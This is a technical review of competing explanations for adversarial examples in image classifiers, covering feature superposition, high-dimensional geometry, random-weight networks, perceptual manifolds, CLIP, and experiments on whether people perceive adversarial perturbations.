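*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In the simplest case, one number holds two features, $h=x_1-x_2$. A later layer recovers the first as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). This fails when both features are present, which happens in only 0.25% of inputs if each appears independently in 5%.

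The cutoff at zero is essential. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that as the two features become sparser, this readout recovers them almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Larger layers can represent many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every overlap is 0.1, one active feature with a value of 1 adds 0.1 to the reading of every other feature. An offset of −0.1, applied before the cutoff, cancels this addition.

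### How small nudges add up

An attacker can defeat that offset by changing many features at once. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.05. Each nudge moves the target's reading by only 0.005, but together they move it by

$$50\times0.1\times0.05=0.25 .$$

An offset of −0.1 still leaves a reading of 0.15, so the network detects a feature that is absent from the image. If the nudges had random signs, they would typically move the reading by 0.005 × √50 ≈ 0.035, and the offset would remove all of it.

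The effect of overlap also depends on the norm used to limit the attack. If the attacker may change every feature by 0.05, including the target, the target's reading moves by 0.30, six times as far as without overlap. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the same overlaps increase the largest possible shift by a factor of only √(1 + 50 × 0.1²) ≈ 1.22. Gorton and Lewis add that errors can build up through a network, because each layer passes its false readings to the next.

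### Controlling superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the link to adversarial examples in a network that compresses a list of features and then tries to restore it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\max(0,\;W^\top h+b).$$

Without superposition, the weights that connect the inputs to the first restored feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, and an attacker can use every extra entry. Vulnerability to perturbations a tenth as long as the average input rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of this carries over to practical networks.

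Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They controlled superposition through sparsity, training 30 models on data in which the share of active features ranged from 100% to 10%. Models store more features when features are active less often. Each stored feature has a weight vector with a length of about 1, so the sum of all squared weights, divided by 20, gives the number of features per dimension. A model that stores 60 features has about 3 per dimension.

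Their attack added a little noise before taking one gradient step, because a unit below its cutoff has no gradient to follow. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs, as in the example with two features in one number. Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, since sparser inputs give an attacker fewer active units to exploit.

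They then reversed the experiment, training models on inputs that were half clean and half attacked. At the same sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to fool. In one pair of models, the average overlap was about twice as large after standard training as after adversarial training. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as their number.

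However, adversarial training has a limited effect on superposition. In a brief trial by Elhage and colleagues, it removed superposition completely only when the attacks had a norm 80% as large as the input's.

### Recognisable features and an average-case objective

This mechanism could produce adversarial examples even if people shared all of the network's features. For example, a network might store features that people recognise, such as "floppy ear", "wheel" and "feather", along overlapping directions. Slightly changing many features like "wheel" and "feather" could then make the network detect a floppy ear. A blend of many unrelated features might look like noise, which is how Gorton and Lewis explain the appearance of adversarial perturbations.

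Superposition persists because training minimises average error. Elhage and colleagues show that when features are very sparse, the loss depends mostly on inputs with a single active feature, where interference is small or falls below the cutoff. Storing an extra feature therefore reduces average error despite occasional interference. An attacker creates an input in which dozens of features change slightly in a coordinated way, which almost never happens in the training data. More data would not help, because superposition remains the best solution even with unlimited data.

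Gorton and Lewis describe standard training as minimising average interference and adversarial training as minimising worst-case interference. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. On this account, the training objective is a major cause of adversarial examples, but sparse features and a limited number of dimensions are also necessary.

A defender of the features explanation can answer, as with feature averaging, that the corrupted reading is itself a useful, non-robust feature under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the fragility to the network, arguing that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on whether its direction interferes with the directions that decide the class.

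*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to combine the two explanations. Using the same toy model, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, treating the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while standard training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. Storing fewer features means less superposition, so on this account adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features.

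The data made this result likely, though. When a tenth of the features are active, a typical attack has a length of about 1, while an active weak feature has a value of about 0.19. The attacker can completely overwrite the weak feature, so storing it helps little. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by dropping fragile features, but not that this happens in image classifiers.

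### Measuring superposition in ResNet18

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions and approximately rebuilds a layer's output from only a few of them at a time. They applied it to ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active directions (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer, less entangled features should be easier to rebuild.

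They also counted the active features in clean and attacked images. The original plot exaggerated the difference because of a bug, which they corrected on 15 September 2025. The table shows the averages used in the corrected plot, with the ratio to clean images in brackets.

| Part of the network | Clean images | One-step attack (FGSM) | Multi-step attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 (1.3) | 40.4 (1.1) |
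| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 (1.3) | 42.1 (1.3) |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 (1.1) | 75.9 (1.2) |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 (1.0) | 101.5 (1.4) |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 (1.0) | 351.4 (2.8) |

The jump in the last stage under PGD fits the idea that false readings build up from layer to layer. But the one-step attack hardly changes the count there, so activating many extra features may be only one way to fool a network. The comparison also has no control with random noise. An autoencoder may need more directions to reconstruct any unusual output, whether or not interference caused it.

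The reconstruction test has a similar weakness. If adversarial training made a layer's outputs vary in fewer ways, those outputs would be easier to reconstruct even if no features overlapped. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no alternative explanation, but they did not test this one. Shi and colleagues also cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses.

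Gorton and Lewis also could not set the amount of superposition in a real network. Their ResNet18 results show that adversarial training changes a proxy for superposition, but they do not show that reducing superposition would make the network robust.

### Setting superposition with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to a direct test by forcing a network to pass its information through a narrow layer. In their synthetic task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct answer after every perturbation and count an attack as successful only if that answer stayed the same. With one dimension per class, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. The next table shows robust accuracy (%) as they added more classes.

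| Size of the narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

These results help answer an objection to the earlier toy models, that networks with more features may be easier to fool simply because an attacker has more to exploit. Crowding matters more than the number of classes here, since ten classes in five dimensions give 87.2%, while eight in two dimensions give 11.1%.

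Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best ℓ2 perturbation for moving an input from class s to class t:

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_s),$$

where $W_e$ contains the weights leading into the narrow layer, and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions that the network reads for the two classes. Perturbations found by PGD closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. The match alone is weak evidence, since the formula gives the best such perturbation for any linear network, with or without superposition.

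The transfer results are more informative. Separately trained networks arranged the class directions differently when the inputs were uncorrelated, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred. Superposition could therefore explain why adversarial examples transfer even if no single feature is brittle.

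The results for photographs support the superposition explanation less well. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and trained it on CIFAR-10. When the layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes, attacks also shifted the scores of uninvolved classes, and the overlaps predicted the pattern of these shifts well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but accuracy against perturbations of size 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%.

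Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that the vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images improved with more dimensions. The figures also show that giving every class its own dimension made the network hardly any more robust. Superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, might still be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

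### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction and found that it fails. They used sparse autoencoders to work out each feature's share p of a layer's total activity, then calculated an effective number of features:

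$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}.$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4, while four with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. Dividing this effective count, F, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

On two-class tasks, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, sometimes by as much as a factor of two. On ten-class tasks, it tended to reduce the number, by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later ones gained many.

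This is strong evidence against the simple prediction, but it doesn't rule out interference as a cause. A wide layer may have room to add features while keeping their directions apart, and the measure does not record how much those directions overlap. Bereska and colleagues' ResNet experiments also used different images and a different proxy from Gorton and Lewis's, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

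### The dispute over width and depth

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks for *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than wide, shallow ones for the same amount of computation. One network with 35 blocks of layers was more robust than another with 33 blocks that were two to five times as wide. These results contradict another prediction by critics, that deep, narrow networks should be easier to fool because superposition should be worse in narrow layers.

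Defenders of the superposition account reply that it makes no such prediction. They argue that two networks that learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons may have similar amounts of superposition, however the neurons are arranged. The critics answer that a narrow layer must hold more information per neuron than a wide one to represent as much about each image.

That answer rests on an untested assumption, because Huang and colleagues did not measure superposition. A wide layer might use its extra room to store more features, which would leave it just as crowded. A deep network can also spread its features over many layers, so no single layer has to represent them all. Making the networks deeper and narrower improved robustness only until the ratio of the number of blocks to the total of the width settings reached about 7 to 3, after which robustness fell quickly.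 All the networks were adversarially trained, so the results do little to explain why standard training produces brittle ones.

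## High-dimensional geometry as a cause in its own right

Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to high-dimensional geometry rather than to brittle features or the training objective. They argue that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every input is close to a point that the classifier classifies differently, whatever it has learned.

### Concentration of measure

If you paint one hemisphere of an ordinary sphere of radius 1 red, about 45% of the surface is more than 0.1 away from the red half. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, less than one part in seven million of the surface is that far away. This effect is called concentration of measure. It holds for any region that covers half the sphere, because an isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least as much of the surface lies within a given distance of that region as of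 a hemisphere.

If a classifier labels at most half of such a sphere "cat", almost every point on the sphere is either outside the cat region or close to a point outside it.

### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on an invented task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as "Adversarial Spheres". One class consists of points on a sphere of radius 1, and the other of points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, both in 500 dimensions. A perfect classifier only has to measure the distance from the centre.

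They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it, moving each point only along its own sphere so that its correct label never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

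Their theorem applies to any classifier for this task. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, then

$$\text{average distance to the nearest error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share μ left in its tail. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error within about 0.10 on average, and an error rate of one in ten million puts it within about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance. The 60 networks they trained, of three designs, all came close to this limit.

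The theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors. It doesn't explain why the classifier makes those errors, which are avoidable on this task. A small network whose hidden units square their inputs made no errors when it was trained on new points at every step, so it had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the same spheres from a modest number of examples.

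In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started the squaring network from weights that classified every point correctly, then trained it on cross-entropy. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find adversarial examples. They attribute this to the objective, since average cross-entropy does not directly track accuracy. So even here, training introduced the errors, and geometry explains only why a few errors end up close to everything.

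On real data, a network can be far less robust than the geometric limit allows. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of images and whose average distance from an image is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry of the digits requires.

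*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the same reasoning to photographs with Gaussian noise added. This requires no assumptions about photographs, because the noise itself is concentrated. If a flat boundary separates the noisy copies of an image that a network misclassifies from the rest, the share misclassified gives the distance from the image to the nearest error. In two examples, this calculation predicted distances of 0.081 and 0.246, and attacks found errors at 0.159 and 0.189. Small adversarial perturbations and heavy noise may therefore lead to the same errors. This does not explain why networks make so many errors in noise.

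### A theorem that covers perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that does not depend on errors. Scale an image's n values to lie between 0 and 1, so that every possible image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

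$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The exponent here includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the class fills the cube evenly and grows as the class is concentrated in a smaller region. The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every point in the cube, with no option to answer "don't know".

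For an evenly spread class, the theorem implies that at least 85% of images would be misclassified or vulnerable at the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and at least 99.3% at a budget of 1. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the theorem's lower bound is negative even for an evenly spread class, so it guarantees nothing.

### Why photographs escape the theorem

People recognise photographs despite these perturbations, so the theorem's assumptions must fail for photographs. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that whether a robust classifier exists depends on how concentrated the data is in small-volume subsets of the input space.

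A classifier is robust on an image only if the image lies inside the region with the correct label, at least ε from its boundary. In high dimensions, almost all of such a region's volume is near the boundary. If you remove the outer 1% of the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume is left. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This concentration isn't enough to guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes might be concentrated in the same small volume. But if the classes occupy regions more than 2ε apart, a robust classifier exists, although the proof doesn't provide a way to learn it.

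Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how small these volumes are for photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. For the seed photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, an average class fits in about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume. This estimate is rough because they had to add altered copies of the images to get enough data, but only an enormous error would matter. With a density that high, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for perturbations shorter than about 28, half the diagonal of the cube.

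Yet attacks did get easier as images got larger. The study trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For the most robust food classifier at each resolution, the typical change per value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from 0.018 to 0.0075. The perturbation's total length still rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the larger image has 39 times as many values. The change per value therefore fell less than it would have if a perturbation of fixed length were always enough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks.

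Shafahi and colleagues had already found a reason to doubt that the number of dimensions causes adversarial examples. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that if every classifier for the original digits has adversarial examples at some distance, every classifier for digits twice as wide has them at twice that distance. Doubling the width also doubles the length of the image vector, so the best possible robustness relative to that length stays the same. Networks with standard training were still much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attribute to weak training. Adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling.

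Shafahi and colleagues also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, to networks trained on digits enlarged to 3,136 values. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of dimensions, which would make the data much of the cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* also concludes that geometry of this kind probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

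### Networks with random weights

An untrained network has learned no features and minimised no objective, so if it is already vulnerable to adversarial examples, something else must cause them.

The simplest case is a linear classifier with random weights w. In d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given input x, so the score $w^\top x$ is typically only about 1/√d of the largest value it could have with weights and an input of those lengths. The distance from x to the decision boundary is therefore about

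$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

For a CIFAR-sized image, this distance is 1.8% of the image's ℓ2 length. If every pixel value is 0.5, the distance is exactly 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget. For an ImageNet-sized image, the distance is about 0.26% of the length.

Several teams proved that random fully connected networks are about as fragile, at first only when each layer was narrower than the one before, and later for any width. Proofs for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, took longer. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) proved that random convolutional networks also have nearby adversarial examples, for any fixed depth and any width. But the distance in this theorem depends on the number of channels (values at each position), and a colour photograph has only three, too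 few for the bound to be useful.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to about 1/√d of the input's length, where d now counts all the input values. They also showed that a single gradient step finds the adversarial example with a probability of at least 95%. The proof combines three facts that usually hold for random weights:

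1. The network's score is at most some constant a, in either direction.
2. The gradient of the score with respect to the input has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore keeps a length of at least 2C/3 throughout that distance. Following it for the full 2a/C changes the score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. None of these constants grows with the size of the image. But the theorem requires a fixed number of layers, more input channels than photographs have, and smooth activations, which excludes the ordinary ReLU.

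These results suggest that networks are brittle by default and that standard training fails to fix this. That would strengthen the criticism that the training objective does not reward stability. This omission might do no harm if networks started out stable, but the objective does nothing to make a network stable if it starts out brittle.

Brittleness left over from random weights can't be the whole explanation, though. Two networks with different random weights are sensitive in unrelated directions, so a perturbation made for one should rarely fool the other. Leftover brittleness also can't explain the fixed-shift experiment, in which a new network learned to recognise real cats from adversarial perturbations. It more plausibly explains the adversarial bugs that fool one network but contain nothing useful for another to learn. The theorems also cover only untrained networks, and training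 can add brittleness, as it did with the squaring network and as the results on implicit bias show for two-layer networks.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues also attribute adversarial examples to high dimension, but they mean the dimension of a network's learned perceptual manifold. They define this manifold, for a given class, as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. The set for "cat" includes confidently recognised photographs of cats, along with any static that the network classifies as "cat" with a probability that high.

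To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient ascent until the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

Equal variance in ten directions and none elsewhere gives an estimate of 10. The other estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In a space of dimension d, the share of samples for which this ratio exceeds r is $r^{-d}$. The median ratio is therefore 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.035 in twenty. With a realistic number of samples, this method underestimates high dimensions, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

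| Images and network | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, natural images | Neighbour estimate, network | Neighbour estimate, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | over 130,000 of 150,528 | about 20 | – | – |

Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment. They argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the space and so passes close to every image. To make the argument precise, they model the perceptual manifold as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point is then

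$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In the paper's example with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with every dimension.

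A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. The largest perturbation allowed at 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so even this space-filling ellipsoid is too far away for an ordinary attack to reach. High dimension alone does not make a set close. Under the same formula, an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but tiny radii has an expected squared distance of about 512, the same as between two random points.

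The theory predicts that more robust networks have perceptual manifolds that are lower in dimension and further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The average participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, still far above the 10 for natural images. The squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter. A group of ImageNet networks gave similar results.

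### Whether high dimension causes the brittleness

The sampling method may produce part of this correlation. Sampling starts from a noise image and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the network is brittle, the image barely changes, so the collection of samples still looks like noise. For a million images of pure uniform noise, the participation ratio would be about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, almost exactly the values measured for the standard networks. The samples belong to the perceptual manifold, so its high dimension is real. But if the samples have barely changed from noise, the measurement shows little beyond the fact that a small change to any noise image produces a confident answer.

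The fixed confidence threshold is another problem. Standard networks often assign a probability of 95% or more to the correct class when they classify an image correctly, while robust networks assign 60–70%. A threshold of 90% therefore excludes much more of what a robust network recognises. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by the same positive number would change which inputs pass the threshold without changing any label or the robust accuracy.

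*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, started from a training image of a different class instead of from noise. It searched a random flat slice of the input space for a confident example of the target class. In three dimensions, a line usually meets a plane but misses another line. Similarly, the dimension of a class region can be worked out from the smallest slice that reliably meets it. On CIFAR-10, these regions also had more than 3,000 dimensions.

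But in that study, higher dimension was associated with better networks. The dimension rose with more training data and wider layers, and was lower when networks learned random labels. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were also more robust to random noise and 15 kinds of image corruption. Fort and colleagues did not measure robustness to adversarial attacks, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but together they show that high dimension is not a reliable sign of fragility in general.

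The 18 networks also differ mainly in how they were trained to resist attacks. Such training could produce both robustness and a lower-dimensional perceptual manifold without one causing the other. A better test would reduce the dimension without using perturbed images and then measure robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues point out that training can change the dimension of the perceptual manifold but not the number of pixels. If they are right that this dimension matters, the training objective could help determine it, which would make their account compatible with the one that attributes adversarial examples to training.

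### CLIP and the training objective

Salvatore and colleagues looked for the same gap in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from photographs and their captions instead of a fixed list of classes. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors and measures how well they match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They defined CLIP's perceptual manifold for a text as all images whose similarity to it is at least 0.6.

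At CIFAR-10 size, the participation ratio was about 2,650 for "a photo of a cat" and 2,652 for "a photo of a truck", compared with 10 and 11 for real photographs. At CLIP's full input size, it was above 135,000, out of 150,528 dimensions. A prompt of random letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". No feature of the training photographs could correspond to that string of letters, so the size of these regions seems to have little to do with what the text means. However, the threshold makes the comparison with photographs awkward, because a real photograph of a cat typically has a similarity of only about 0.3 to a simple description of it and so would not belong to CLIP's own perceptual manifold for cats.

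Other evidence shows more directly that CLIP is easy to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues added a small classifier to CLIP's image encoder and compared it with three ordinary, undefended image networks. The CLIP version was fooled by the smallest perturbation in 9 of 12 combinations of data set and resolution. The networks differed in design and training data as well as objective, and the added classifier was itself trained on class labels.

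So brittleness does not require an image encoder to learn from a fixed set of class labels. That does not clear the objective, because CLIP's training has more in common with ordinary classification than it seems. CLIP trains on batches of N matching images and captions. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image i and caption j, the part of the loss that matches images to captions is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

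where τ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. A second part does the same for matching captions to images. This is cross-entropy, with the captions in the batch taking the place of classes. It is also an average over unmodified images, so a small perturbation that would make an image match the wrong caption adds nothing to the loss.

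## Whether robust features are the ones people use

Tests with people do not fully support the view, common among researchers, that brittle features are alien to people and robust ones are human. If it were right, perturbations that fool standard networks would not affect people's judgements, but they do, weakly. Networks trained to resist these perturbations would also classify images much as people do. They share some human sensitivities, but they disagree with people about many images that people classify with confidence. The experiments that showed brittle features to be predictive did not test this view, because they involved no human observers.

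### Adversarial images seen for a fraction of a second

People rarely misclassify a photograph when they have time to look at it, which would hide any weak effect of a perturbation. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) therefore showed 38 participants each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast noise. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations came from attacks on ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 out of 255, which people can see but which rarely changes their answer if they have time to look.

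Any noise makes a briefly shown image harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, which kept the noise equally strong but broke its match with the picture. The flipped perturbation changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks that were not used in the attack. People made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment and gives the increase in the error rate as 4 to 9 percentage points.

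Another version, with perturbations limited to 40/255, offered participants no correct answer. They might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the target class significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance. General damage to the image can't explain a preference for one wrong answer over another, so the perturbations must contain something that people associate with the target class.

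The limits in these two versions were eight and ten times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. Elsayed and colleagues also noticed that the perturbed images looked less like the target class when the attack used fewer networks. An attack on many networks has to alter features that the networks share, so the experiment provides little evidence about bugs in a single network. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in the cat-and-dog task, the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped perturbation. They concede that the perturbation may partly work by hiding details that people need.

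### Guessing a network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a network had given to an image. The first of their eight experiments used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet confidently labels as objects, such as a golden blob that it labels "bagel". Participants saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and one taken at random from the other patterns, and chose AlexNet's 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was between 81% and 91%.

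In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers objected that this share can be high even when agreement is rare. In one experiment, participants chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images. Guessing gives one match on average, so two matches were enough to put a participant above chance. The original analysis also counted half of the participants with exactly one match, so 45% of participants guessing at random would have been counted as agreeing with the network. The table shows the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

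| Images | Labels or images to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, random alternative | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's second choice as alternative | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
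| Computer-generated objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

By definition, a person must still be able to recognise the object in an adversarial example, and only the last three rows meet this requirement. Agreement was highest for the patches, which are plainly visible and sometimes look like small versions of the target class. Agreement on the digits was only five points above chance.

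How often people agree with the network also depends on the alternative labels they are offered. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the abstract patterns and offered only labels that shared an obvious visual property with the pattern. For a bright orange curve that the network labels "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. With random alternatives, people seem to have used colour and outline to rule out unlikely labels. The network was more than 99% confident with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

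Dujmović and colleagues also showed people 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. When the alternative labels were tempting, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance. Networks can therefore share features with one another that they don't share with people.

Zhou and Firestone had expected some limit of this kind. They doubted that anyone could guess the target class when an attack makes a minuscule change to every pixel, and suggested that the cause might be the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when an object changes only in colour or pose, which people can see clearly but ignore.

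### Small perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations of ordinary size by showing participants two copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials participants had to choose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. The visible object could not help them choose, because it was the same in both copies. They could look for as long as they wanted. A general preference for the cleaner or sharper copy would not make their answers change with the question.

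With changes of at most 2/255, people chose the copy that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, where chance was 50%. A network not used in the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. Across four limits from 2/255 to 16/255, people's preference averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. About 390 people took part, and the effect appeared for all four pairs of target classes. Other participants, asked to name the object in a single perturbed image, made few errors even at 16/255.

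The experiment shows that people can detect some of what fools a network, so these perturbations are not meaningless to them. But a human-consistent feature is one that people also use for the same judgement, and the experiment does not show that they do, since nobody mistook the omelette for a cat.

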